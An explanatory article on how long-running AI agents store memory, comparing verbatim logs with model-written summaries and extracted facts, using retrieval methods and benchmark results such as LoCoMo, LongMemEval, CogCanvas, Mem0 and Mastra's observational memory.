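# Verbatim logs or rewritten summaries as the memory of long-running AI agents

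## How an AI agent keeps a memory, and the two designs in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some text, picks an action such as searching the web or editing a file, and receives the result as more text. Its memory is stored text from earlier in its work that a program can give back to the model. Agents that finish a job in a few minutes barely need a memory, but an agent that maintains a codebase for weeks or serves as someone's assistant for a year does, because its history soon exceeds what the model can read at once. Developers can keep every message and result word for word and search the record when a question comes up, or they can have a model write summaries and rewrite them as new events arrive. Most working systems do some of each, and researchers disagree about which record an agent should depend on.

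### Why the model needs a memory outside itself

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers set in training, don't change, and its only other source of information is the text of the current call. A chat assistant seems to remember the previous message because the program around the model includes that message in the new call. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute two familiar faults of agents to this statelessness: they lose track of long tasks and repeat earlier mistakes.

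Each model also has a context window, the most text it can read in one call. Providers measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and that they bill for. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Windows have grown fast. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) compared models as of January 2024 and found windows ranging from 2,000 tokens, for Meta's first Llama model, to 200,000. Later models have even larger windows.

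A larger context window delays the problem. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at every step, the next call after 500 steps is 500,000 tokens long, and the 500 calls together come to about 125 million tokens, because each call repeats everything before it. Many providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier call unchanged (prompt caching), which lowers the bill but doesn't shorten the input. Packer and colleagues also cite evidence that models recall the beginning and end of a long input better than its middle, so text that fits may still go unused. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in the position paper *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* that fitting everything into the window requires knowing in advance how far back the relevant past will reach.

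### One allergy in two records

Suppose a user planning a birthday dinner tells her assistant in week one that she has a severe peanut allergy. In week nine she sends it a link to a snack bar and asks whether the bar is safe for her. In between are eight weeks of calendar changes, travel bookings and draft emails, far more than the context window holds. This example extends one in *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

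The raw log is a verbatim record of messages, tool calls and results, in order. It keeps the user's sentence as she typed it, with its date and the surrounding conversation about the dinner. Developers often make the log append-only, which means a program can add entries but cannot change or remove them. A stretch of the log, such as the dinner conversation, is called an episode.

Summary memory is text that a model writes to stand in for episodes, such as a paragraph, a list of extracted facts, or lessons for next time. If the summary contains the line "severe peanut allergy", the agent can easily answer the question in week nine, with less computation than searching eight weeks of log would take. Zhu and colleagues worry that the model may instead compress the allergy into something like "dietary preferences". The agent then has no particular reason to check the ingredients for peanuts,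 and nothing in the summary shows that a detail is missing.

A model writes summaries on two occasions. In compaction, when the window is nearly full, the program has a model summarize most of its contents and continues with the summary in place of the original messages, so that the agent can carry on with its current work. Consolidation merges new episodes into an existing summary memory, usually by rewriting it. For example, every Sunday the assistant's program might give a model the user's current profile and the week's conversations and ask for a new profile. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, describes the aim of consolidation as turning short-term traces into structured, general, long-term knowledge. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise uses "consolidation" only for lasting changes across interactions, not for compressing an active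 context.

Compaction may affect the sentence about the allergy once, on the day the user typed it. Weekly consolidation rewrites the memory eight times before the question arrives, and each rewrite can keep, soften or drop the sentence. If each rewrite had a 0.98 probability of preserving it (an invented figure) and the rewrites failed independently, the sentence would remain intact after all eight about 85 per cent of the time.

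### How an agent finds a passage again

A stored passage helps an agent only if it gets back into the context window. Retrieval is the search for stored text relevant to the current question, and it relies mostly on three techniques.

Embedding search compares passages by meaning. A model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program turns the question into a vector too and returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Embedding search can connect "Is this snack safe?" with "peanuts make my throat close up", though they share no words. It does worse with exact strings,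 since two order numbers that differ in one digit have almost the same vector.

Keyword search compares words. Its usual scoring rule, BM25, adds up a term for every word *w* of the question that the passage contains:

IDF(*w*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *L*avg is the average length. IDF is large for words that few passages contain, so "peanut" counts far more than "the". The constants *k* and *b*, often about 1.2 and 0.75, make each further repetition of a word count for less and keep long passages from ranking higher just because they are long. A search for "peanut" will find the user's message from week one if it contains that word, but a search for the snack bar's brand name will not.

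Reranking is a second pass over search results, in which a model reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower than embedding search, which processes passages in advance, or keyword search, which only counts words. Reranking a whole log would take too long, so the program reranks a shortlist of perhaps fifty passages and keeps the best few. It cannot recover a passage that the shortlist missed.

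*Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies twelve well-known memory systems. Eleven use embedding search, and four of those also use keyword search. An agent can also search more than once. *General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025) describes an agent that plans a search, reads the results, judges whether they are sufficient, and searches again if they are not. This method suits the snack question well. The user never mentions peanuts in week nine, but an agent that opens the link and reads the ingredients can then search its memory for "peanuts".

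### Two systems from 2023

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues filled a simulated town with twenty-five characters, each controlled by a language model. Every character had a memory stream, a plain-English list of what it had done and seen, including entries as minor as "The refrigerator is empty". To choose what the model should read before acting, the program scored every entry for recency, importance and relevance. It multiplied the recency score by 0.995 for every hour of game time since it had last retrieved the entry. Importance was a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigned when the program stored the entry, such as 2 for cleaning a room or 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance was the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program rescaled each score to between 0 and 1, added the three with equal weights, and put the top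 entries into the prompt.

Under this rule, the allergy message would have a raw recency score of about 0.001 if the agent had not retrieved it for eight weeks, so it would need high importance and relevance scores to be retrieved. The model has to guess the message's importance before anyone has asked about a snack, but the risk is limited because a low rating moves the entry down the ranking without deleting it.

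When the researchers asked the student character Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, and he had only the bare list to draw on, he named Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often but hardly spoke to. They therefore added reflections. Whenever the importance scores of recent events summed to more than 150, two or three times a game day, the program showed the model the latest 100 entries and asked for three questions they could answer. The program then retrieved entries for each question and asked for five insights, with the numbers of the entries behind each. It stored the insights in the stream with pointers to those entries. These pointers were an early form of the provenance link, which connects a line of summary to the passages it came from. With reflections available, Klaus picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

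Park and colleagues also tried the opposite approach. They condensed all of the café owner Isabella's experiences into one summary and asked what she was passionate about. The answer was about collaborations and cleanliness. When they retrieved particular memories instead, the answer was about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party. These two anecdotes prove little, but they illustrate the complaint against each design. Raw observations were not enough for a judgment of Klaus's friends, and the summary lost what was particular to Isabella.

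Packer and colleagues at Berkeley modelled MemGPT on the operating system, which makes a computer's memory look larger than it is by moving data to disk and back. MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a small notepad of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is, say, 70 per cent full, the program inserts a warning so that the model can save what it needs to the notepad or an outside store. When the window is full, the program evicts a batch of old messages, for instance half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the previous summary and the evicted messages. This recursive summary sits at the head of the queue, and its oldest contents have been through every rewrite since the conversation began.

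The evicted messages stay in a database indefinitely, and the model can search them by calling a function. By week nine the recursive summary might no longer mention the allergy, but the model could still find the original sentence if it searched for it. In the paper's own test, GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5 per cent of questions about old chats with search and 32.1 per cent with only a summary.

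### Which record the agent relies on

Both systems kept a log and a summary, and so do most of their successors. In the classification by Wu and colleagues, eleven of the twelve systems archive raw messages and also extract, merge or summarize them. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless count three of these eleven (Mem0, LightMem and MemOS) as summary-centric, because they answer mainly from compact written memories rather than from the archived messages.

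The dispute is therefore over what the agent reads by default before it answers or acts, and which record prevails when the log and the summary conflict. In Generative Agents, reflections and observations were ranked together, while in MemGPT the summary was always in view and the log was available only on request. If the log is authoritative, the user's profile works like an index that a program can delete and rebuild from the log. If the summary is authoritative, the log is at best a backup, and the agent treats any mistake in the profile as fact.

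Many designers set no rule for which memory prevails when two conflict, so the outcome depends on which one the search engine ranks higher. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose stored state carries over from one task to the next, describes an old summary that overrides fresh evidence merely because it "retrieves more strongly". For example, a line like "no known allergies", left over from an earlier rewrite, can match a question about food safety better than the rambling message that contradicts it.

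### The case for the log

The main argument for the log is that a model writes a summary before the questions arrive, so it "must guess what will matter" (*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues call this the write-before-query barrier, and conclude that for any summary of fixed size there is some question it cannot answer.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proves the point with a small example. Suppose the history is *n* flips of a fair coin, and a later question asks for the result of one flip. A writer who must finish the memory before hearing the question, and cannot go back to the history, needs *n* bits to be certain of answering correctly. Any two different histories differ in at least one flip, so if both led to the same memory, the agent would give the same answer about that flip and be wrong in one case. Each of the 2ⁿ possible histories therefore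 needs its own memory, and telling 2ⁿ memories apart takes *n* bits. A writer who hears the question first and still has the history needs only one bit.

Coin flips are the hardest case for a summary, because no flip reveals anything about another and the question may be about any of them. Real logs are repetitive, and most of their lines never matter. The paper notes that the gap depends on how many answers future questions can call for. An agent that only reports an account balance needs just a one-line summary. A personal assistant can be asked about almost anything, so the argument still mostly holds for it.

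Pink and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that some events happen only once. The user may mention her allergy a single time, and a method that learns from repetition will treat that mention as noise. The researchers want agents to store particular events together with when, where and why they happened, as human episodic memory does, and they warn that compression "may lose key details". They would also have developers periodically train the stored contents into the model's weights, so their proposal is not a pure log.

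Some questions require an exact record. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* lists some, such as what happened at one step, how an object's state changed, and how often the agent took a particular action. A summary with the words "tried several fixes" keeps only an interpretation of events, so nobody can count the fixes from it.

Several of these papers borrow programming's distinction between compiling code ahead of time and compiling it just in time, when it runs. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) states the goal formally. Given a request *q* and a history *H*, the memory system should find the smallest context that leads to the agent's best performance on *q*. A summary written ahead of time has to approximate that context without *q*. A just-in-time system keeps *H* and builds the context after *q* arrives, which requires extra searching and reading on every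 request.

### The case for summaries

The argument for summaries starts with the expense of reading a long log. Storage is hardly a problem, since an assistant that produces 100,000 tokens a day logs 5.6 million in eight weeks, or about twenty megabytes of text. Search also gets harder as the log grows, because more passages resemble the right one. After a year, a hundred passages may contain the word "snack". Zhu and colleagues want agents to be able to fall back on the log, but they call reading it by default wasteful because most questions don't need that much detail, and long inputs cost money, take time and can make answers worse.

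Much of a log is also wrong. It records the agent's false starts, failed commands and mistaken conclusions in the same format as the facts. Luo and colleagues report findings that letting memory grow without restriction harms an agent's performance, because errors in the store spread into later work. The model can treat a retrieved transcript of a failed attempt as an example to follow. A summary can leave out the failed attempt and keep the reason it failed.

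The most fundamental argument for summaries is that they can generalize. If ten software releases fail because the same setting is missing, one line naming that setting helps an agent more than the ten transcripts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes the appeal of an agent that condenses its accumulated experience into reusable text and so improves without any change to the model's weights. It then reports experiments in which this fails.

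Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, calculate how many worked examples an agent must store if it generalizes poorly from them. In a field with *k* basic concepts where each task combines two, there are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose an agent that retrieves worked examples gets the stored pairs right but has an accuracy of at most *a* on the others, whatever examples it reads. To reach an overall accuracy of *t*, it must store at least a fraction (*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of all pairs. With 20 concepts, *a* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9, that means storing examples for 152 of the 190 pairs. An agent that can learn the underlying rule through training may need far fewer examples, depending on how complex the rule is.

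The bound disappears if the model can work out the rule from the examples in front of it, because *a* then rises to the target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they accept that a rule written in plain text can generalize when the agent retrieves and applies it. Advocates of summary memory are counting on the model to write such rules. This won't work if the model writes a rule that is false or that holds only for the episodes it came from.

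Xu and colleagues favor neither design. They compare all such memory, whether logs or rewritten summaries, to a diary that helps only someone who opens it at the right page, because the model that reads it never changes. They want a separate way for lasting lessons to enter the model's weights. They concede that people can inspect and reverse external memory, and that updating weights continually and reliably is an unsolved problem, which leaves developers with text for now.

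Researchers nearly agree that summaries should not simply replace the original record. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* favours consolidation but warns that a system that generalizes too early may rely on too little evidence and amplify an early mistake. It recommends that summaries keep links to their evidence and not replace it by default. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), which argues for verbatim storage, concludes that structure should "augment verbatim text, not replace it".

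## Answering questions about old conversations: verbatim text against extracted facts

Conversations make it easy to measure what a rewritten memory loses, because a tester can put a fact into an early session and ask for it many sessions later. Most researchers use two benchmarks. LoCoMo has ten long, machine-written conversations between pairs of invented people, with questions about what they told each other. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. In the standard short version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of chat history, most of it irrelevant. Some questions ask for one detail, others for facts from several sessions, for dates, or for the latest version of something that changed. Thirty have no answer in the history, and the right response is to say so.

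LongMemEval makes the important facts easy to miss. For example, a user asks for help with car insurance and mentions in passing that they have bought a car. But as *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, every target is a fact that someone explicitly stated in the chats. LongMemEval therefore measures recall, and a good score doesn't show that a memory system can draw general lessons from experience. That ability is a large part of the case for summaries.

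### One pipeline, two kinds of stored text

Comparisons between memory products rarely isolate the effect of the stored text, because the products also search differently and use different models to answer. In *CogCanvas*, Tao An (2026) isolated this effect by building one pipeline and changing only what it stored.

In the verbatim version, the program cut each conversation into chunks of 512 characters, roughly 130 tokens, and stored them word for word with the session's date. In the extraction version, gpt-4o-mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and wrote entries of 30 to 60 tokens, which An calls artifacts. Each artifact records a decision, event, relationship or other type of fact, with an exact quotation and any date the model found. The model then made another pass to look for anything it had missed.

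The remaining steps were identical. The program searched the store by meaning and by keyword, reranked the 30 best candidates, and gave the top 15 to gpt-4o, which answered the question. gpt-4o-mini then marked the answer right or wrong against the reference. With no stored text, gpt-4o got 2.3 per cent of the LoCoMo questions right, so it could answer few of them from background knowledge.

| What the pipeline stored | LoCoMo, 699 harder questions | LongMemEval-S, 500 questions |
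|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted artifacts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Chunks with plain embedding search | 27.6% | 64.2% |

Extraction scored 15.9 points lower than verbatim chunks on LoCoMo and 22.0 points lower on LongMemEval-S. On LongMemEval-S, 152 questions were answered correctly only with chunks and 42 only with extracted artifacts. The gap was widest for single details (84.7 per cent against 50.7). Among the answerable questions, it was narrowest for facts that had changed, where chunks led by 77.8 to 69.4 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant on 72 questions. Extraction didn't beat chunks even on changed facts, where it should do best because an extractor can record the new state.

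The LoCoMo figures look low because the 699 questions leave out the 841 easier ones, which need only one stated fact. On those, chunks scored 82.6 per cent and artifacts 49.3 per cent.

The last row of the table shows why extraction can look good in other comparisons. An (2025) first recommended extraction, and an early version of the paper reported 32.4 per cent on LoCoMo for artifacts against 24.6 for chunks. But the artifacts had keyword search, reranking and a graph of linked entries, while the chunks had only embedding search. With the same retrieval methods, verbatim chunks scored higher than artifacts. This result deserves some extra credence because it goes against An's own system.

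The store that held both verbatim chunks and extracted facts did almost as well as chunks alone, and the differences could be due to chance. This suggests that the damage comes from discarding the text, not from writing facts, though it doesn't prove the two stores equal. The advice quoted at the end of the previous section, that structure should augment verbatim text, is based on this result.

### Where the answers went

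To find out how the artifact store failed, An examined 147 LoCoMo questions that the pipeline answered correctly from chunks but missed from artifacts. For 58 of these, the words of the answer appear together in one turn of the conversation, so a program could search the artifact store for them. It found no trace of 17 answers. Another 23 appeared only in a field where the pipeline had copied some surrounding raw text, and never as a fact the model had written down. One of these answers was that Caroline, one of the speakers, is single. The remaining 18 were in the store, but the search or the answering model missed them.

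Matching words can miss an artifact that states a fact in other words, so An repeated the check with a model that judged whether an entry contained enough information to answer the question. Among 115 questions on which the judge had proved reliable, it found a sufficient artifact for only 5. Copied raw text was enough for another 25, and nothing on the shortlist was enough for the remaining 85.

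Many of the lost answers were dates. If a speaker says in a session dated 8 May 2023 that they went to a support group "yesterday", a model can work out from the original sentence and the session's date that they went on 7 May. It can't do this if the extractor recorded only that the speaker went to a support group.

In another experiment, a program deleted random words from the verbatim chunks while the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. As the share of tokens kept fell in four steps from all to a fifth, accuracy dropped from 43.9 per cent to 35.5, 23.9, 14.6 and 9.0. Random deletion is a crude way to summarise, so An also tried a compression tool that chooses which words to drop. Keeping three quarters of the text lowered accuracy only from 47.4 per cent to 46.9, but keeping half lowered it to 36.9. Some of a conversation is padding that a careful compressor can remove with little loss.

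### Ruling out other explanations

The gap persisted when An tested other differences between the stores that could have produced it. Chunks are longer than artifacts, so fifteen chunks gave gpt-4o an average prompt of 2,127 tokens, against 1,191 for fifteen artifacts. Allowing up to 60 artifacts, capped at 2,000 tokens, raised the score only from 28.0 to 29.2 per cent. Search could also have favoured the chunks, since keyword search matches original wording and neighbouring chunks shared 100 characters. The gap was still 14.3 points with embedding search alone and 14.7 without the overlap.

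Extracting the facts with gpt-4o, a stronger model than gpt-4o-mini, raised accuracy only from 29.7 to 30.3 per cent on three of the ten conversations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, both stores improved, but chunks improved more, and the gap grew to 20.7 points. Chunks also scored 13.0 to 17.0 points higher on LoCoMo under each of seven judge models from five companies.

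The size of the stored pieces explains part of the gap. An built another store by cutting the original sentences into pieces about as small as artifacts, and tested it with gpt-4o-mini as the answering model. Given the same amount of text to read, the model scored 36.2 per cent with these small verbatim pieces and 42.8 with chunks. It scored 26.5 with artifacts. So about 6.6 of the 16.3 points between chunks and artifacts came from breaking the conversation into small pieces, which separates a remark from its context. An attributes most of the rest to rewriting.

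All of these tests used one format for the artifacts. Accuracy was higher, at about 36 per cent, when the extractor instead rewrote every utterance as short self-contained statements, changing little more than pronouns to names. In the same round of runs, the usual artifacts scored 30.2 per cent and chunks scored 47.4. Some other extraction design might close the gap, but this one kept nearly everything and still scored about 11 points below chunks.

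### "Please use type hints everywhere"

In the paper's best-known example, a programmer asks an assistant, in turn 3 of a long conversation, to "please use type hints everywhere". Type hints are notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. When someone later asks about the programmer's preferences, the assistant has only a summary, and answers that the user prefers a consistent code style with type hints, omitting the word "everywhere". An assistant that relied on this summary might add hints only to new code.

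The example is evidence against running summaries, not against extraction. The artifact store returned the programmer's sentence exactly, because each artifact includes a quotation. The example comes from a synthetic test with 50 conversations of 50 turns. Early on, An planted four facts, then discarded old turns at intervals and asked for the facts. The artifact store recovered 97.5 per cent of them, verbatim chunks 92.0, and the running summary 19.0.

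With the running summary, the model saw one summary of everything so far plus the last five turns, and it could not search for anything. It scored 5.7 per cent on LoCoMo. Packer and colleagues' MemGPT also keeps a running summary, but its model can search the old messages, and many other systems store a separate summary for each session and search those. The low scores show the danger of compressing a long history into a single passage and keeping only the last few turns besides, but they don't show how well searchable summaries work.

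### Where extraction does better

In another synthetic test, the questions were about why the speakers had made a decision or what it had affected, so each answer needed two planted facts. The pipeline passed 81.0 per cent of these questions with artifacts and about 25 per cent with chunks. Plain embedding search over chunks passed 55.5 per cent. Each planted fact was a single clear statement that fitted exactly one artifact, so the extractor hardly had to judge what was important.

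Extraction lost this advantage on ordinary conversation, where chunks led by 13.1 points on the LoCoMo questions that combine several facts and by 28.1 points on the multi-session questions in LongMemEval. But a team that records its decisions in explicit, one-line statements produces a log closer to the synthetic test than to two friends chatting about their week. Extraction may work better on such a log, though the paper doesn't test this.

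Verbatim text also made the model worse at declining questions it couldn't answer. LoCoMo has 446 questions that rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody said. The model correctly declined 15.0 per cent of them with artifacts and only 6.5 per cent with chunks. Search over the full text usually finds something that resembles an answer, and the model asserts it. If someone asks the birthday planner's assistant which hospital her sister works at, and the log mentions only a hospital that the user once visited, the model may well name that one. An artifact store is sparser, so a search more often returns nothing that fits.

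An tried to fix this by having gpt-4o-mini first check whether the retrieved passages contained an answer, and decline if they didn't. It then declined 59.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 10.8, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 44.6 to 25.6 per cent. Two other methods had the same trade-off. For an assistant that gives medical or legal information, a wrong answer may do more harm than a missing one. The LoCoMo scores in the table above don't measure the ability to decline unanswerable questions, because they cover only answerable ones, and only 30 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval-S test it.

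Extracted facts and verbatim chunks cost nearly the same per correct answer, although lower cost is the usual argument for extraction. Extracting facts from all ten LoCoMo conversations cost $0.13. Answering the 699 questions cost $2.20 with artifacts and $3.84 with chunks, because the prompts and answers were shorter with artifacts. Extraction made each question about 40 per cent cheaper, but the artifact pipeline got fewer questions right, so it cost $11.90 per 1,000 correct answers, against $12.50 for chunks.

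When the cheaper gpt-4o-mini answered the questions, artifacts became more expensive than chunks, at $0.27 in total against $0.23, because extraction cost the same but saved less. At those prices, extraction would start to save money after roughly a hundred questions per conversation. These figures cover questions about finished conversations. The costs are different for an agent that resends its history at every step, as the section on long coding sessions explains.

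### Search method or stored form

Chunks might beat facts with one kind of search but not with another. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested three kinds of stored text with three kinds of search on the 1,540 answerable questions in LoCoMo, using GPT-5-mini as the main model throughout.

The raw store held chunks of three turns with speakers and timestamps. The extracted facts followed Mem0's method, in which a model lists the facts in each session and then decides whether to add each one, use it to update an existing entry, or ignore it. The summaries followed MemGPT's approach and condensed each session into one paragraph. The search methods were embedding search, BM25 keyword search, and a hybrid that pooled the top results of both and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five. The answering model always read five entries. The percentages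 of correct answers were as follows.

| Stored form | Embedding search | Keyword search (BM25) | Hybrid with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters most, reporting that it changes accuracy by 14 to 23 points and the stored form by only 3 to 8. Their results grid gives different ranges. The gap between the best and worst search methods is 10.6 to 27.9 points for a given stored form, and the gap between the best and worst stored forms is 7.8 to 13.3 points for a given search method. The averages still support their conclusion, ranging from 57.1 to 77.2 per cent across search methods and only from 66.3 to 72.7 across stored forms.

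Most of the difference between search methods comes from keyword search, which did badly with every kind of stored text. Without it, moving from embedding search to the hybrid adds 3.2 to 5.1 points, while moving from summaries to raw chunks adds 7.8 under either method. A developer who already has embedding search over session summaries would therefore gain more by storing the raw text than by adding a reranker. The reranker also needs an extra call to a strong model for every question, whereas storing raw chunks needs no model calls.

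Summaries did better than raw chunks only with keyword search, scoring 62.7 per cent against 59.2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a summary has more distinctive words for its length. A three-turn chunk might contain "yes, she loved it" without naming the person or the present. The summary of that session probably names both, so a question that mentions them will match it. Each summary also covers a whole session, so five results span five sessions rather than fifteen turns, which helps when search is poor.

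In An's experiments, by contrast, the search method hardly mattered for raw text. Chunks scored between 43.1 and 43.8 per cent with two kinds of embedding search and with BM25. This is probably because the answering model read 15 passages, so it could still use the right one if it ranked tenth. With five passages, as in Yuan and colleagues' study, the model would miss it. They list the fixed limit of five as a weakness of their study, along with its reliance on a single model and benchmark.

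They also sorted the wrong answers by cause. The model never received enough information to answer 11 to 46 per cent of all questions, depending on the configuration, and it answered 4 to 8 per cent wrongly despite having a relevant passage. They call the larger group retrieval failures, but it includes questions whose answers the extractor or summarizer had already dropped, a loss they acknowledge they didn't measure separately. The finding that most failures happen before the model starts to answer is sound, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to fix the search or the store.

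### The best results for compressed memory

Mem0 is an open-source memory system built on the kind of extraction that Yuan and colleagues imitated. It was designed on the assumption that short, current facts can stand in for a conversation. An reports the developers' own figures for LoCoMo, in which Mem0 scored 66.9 per cent, lower than the 72.9 per cent for a model that reads the whole conversation.

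In return, a developer gets a much shorter prompt, but most of that saving comes from using search instead of putting the whole conversation in the prompt. A full LoCoMo conversation is about 26,000 tokens. In An's pipeline, prompts averaged about 2,100 tokens with chunks and 1,200 with artifacts, so both cut the reading by more than 90%. Mem0's possible advantage over a searchable log is the remaining difference of about 900 tokens per prompt.

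In another test, An ran the official Mem0 software on the 1,540 answerable questions, using gpt-4o for both extraction and answers. Mem0 scored 54.7 per cent, against 69.9 for verbatim chunks and 74.4 for the full conversation, although it could retrieve 30 entries and the chunk store only 15. Mem0 and verbatim chunks scored nearly the same on questions that combine facts, at 44.3 and 46.5 per cent. Mem0 trailed by the most on questions about dates, scoring 19.3 per cent against 59.2 for chunks.

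Commercial assistants had shown related faults earlier. In August 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues had people hold short conversations of three to six sessions with ChatGPT and with Coze, another assistant that memorizes facts about its users, and then ask 97 questions. ChatGPT with gpt-4o got 57.7 per cent right, while the same model got 91.8 per cent right when it read the full sessions. They found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on, and that Coze often failed to record things users had mentioned only indirectly. Both products may have changed considerably since then.

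The highest reported scores for compressed memory come from Mastra, which makes an open-source framework for building agents. *Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which a background model, the Observer, turns old messages into dated notes that replace them in the context window. By default this happens whenever 30,000 tokens of new messages have accumulated, according to The Decoder, in *Mastra's open source AI memory uses traffic light emojis*. One sample note, dated 15 January 2026, records that the user is building a web application due in one week and gives the due date as 22 January. Coloured circles show how important other notes are. When the notes pass 40,000 tokens, another model, the Reflector, condenses them.

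The model reads all of these notes on every call instead of searching them, so a poor search can't leave out the answer. The notes also stay unchanged at the beginning of the prompt, so the agent can get its provider's lower price for repeated input.

On LongMemEval-S, Barnes reports 84.2 per cent with gpt-4o, against 80.1 for Mastra's own retrieval over stored messages and 60.2 for the same model reading the full history. With gpt-5-mini the score was 94.9 per cent. That score is an average that weights six question types equally, including one with only 30 questions. By a simple count, gpt-5-mini got 468 of 500 right, or 93.6 per cent. Mastra promotes its framework partly with these results, and the fairness of the comparison with its own retrieval system depends on how much effort it put into that system.

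The notes differ from An's artifacts in ways that help explain the better scores. The Observer compressed the LongMemEval chats only about sixfold, and the answering model read about 30,000 tokens on average, roughly 25 times as many as An's model read with artifacts. Each note also carries its own date, any date mentioned in the content, and the interval between them, so it preserves the information that Mem0 lost most often. Mastra has shown that light compression with careful dates can match verbatim search on this benchmark, but not whether a short list of facts could.

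Verbatim storage can also score this high. MemMachine stores raw episodes, avoids most extraction, and expands each search result with the passages around it. Its developers report 93.0 per cent on LongMemEval-S in *A Ground-Truth-Preserving Memory System for Personalized AI Agents*. Both designs now score above 90 per cent in their makers' own tests, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them well.

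The LongMemEval score is also weak evidence of how the system handles many rewrites. A history of 115,000 tokens, compressed sixfold, gives about 19,000 tokens of notes, less than half the default threshold for the Reflector. If Barnes used the default settings, the Reflector probably never ran, and the model answered from notes that had been written only once. In October 2026, Mastra's *Research* page claimed 80.6 per cent on BEAM, a memory benchmark with million-token histories. At the same rate of compression, notes on histories that long would pass the threshold several times, so this figure, though also the vendor's own, is better evidence that the system withstands rewriting. Even so, VentureBeat considers the system less suitable for compliance work, where someone may need to recall exactly what a person said.

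### Facts as search keys

In LongMemEval, Wu, Wang and colleagues found a way to use extracted facts while keeping the original text. A memory store can separate the key, which the program compares with the question, from the value, which it gives to the model. In the simplest store, both are the same passage. The researchers first tried different values and got the best results from single rounds of conversation, each consisting of one user message and the reply. Replacing the rounds with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall.

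They then kept the rounds as values and added the extracted facts to the keys. The right rounds appeared in the search results 9.4 per cent more often, and answers were 5.4 per cent more accurate, than when the round alone served as the key. In the allergy example from the previous section, the message "peanuts make my throat close up" might get the additional key "user has a severe peanut allergy". A search for food allergies then finds the message easily, and the model receives the user's own words. If the extractor gets the fact wrong, the program may rank the message badly, but the model doesn't receive the error as something the user said.

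This differs from An's store of both kinds, where artifacts were separate entries that competed with the chunks for the same 15 places. That store did no better than chunks alone. Facts seem to help more as a way of finding the text than as extra text to read, though nobody has compared the two arrangements in one pipeline. TierMem and Lossless Context Management, covered in a later section, extend the idea to whole summaries that link back to the log.

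LongMemEval found that using extracted facts as the stored text lowered accuracy overall but improved it on questions that draw on several sessions. In An's study on the same benchmark, however, artifacts scored 28.1 points below chunks on those questions. The two studies used different extractors and search methods, which may account for the disagreement. Counting the weddings a user attended this year, for example, requires information from every relevant session. More of that information fits into the prompt as short facts than as long passages, but the facts help only if the extractor recorded every wedding.

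## Lessons rewritten after every task: the consolidation experiments of 2026

Questions about old conversations test whether a memory still holds what somebody said. An agent that carries out tasks also needs advice from earlier tasks, such as how to search a certain shop or which setting a program requires. The main hope for summaries is that they can generalize this advice. Usually, a model reads the record of each finished task, writes a lesson, and adds it to a list that the agent reads before later tasks. For as long as the agent works, the model also consolidates the list by merging similar lessons and rewording old ones.

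### From a finished task to a lesson

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* distinguishes case libraries, which record what happened, from strategy-based memory, which records how to act. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example of the second kind, built for agents that use websites. Each entry, called a workflow, briefly describes a sub-task and lists the steps that accomplish it. After an agent buys dry cat food on Amazon, for example, a model extracts the steps for searching for a product, which are likely to recur, and replaces "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. Only attempts that another model judges successful are turned into workflows. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. An agent that had learned to find a place on a map by name reused those steps in a workflow for finding the place's zip code.

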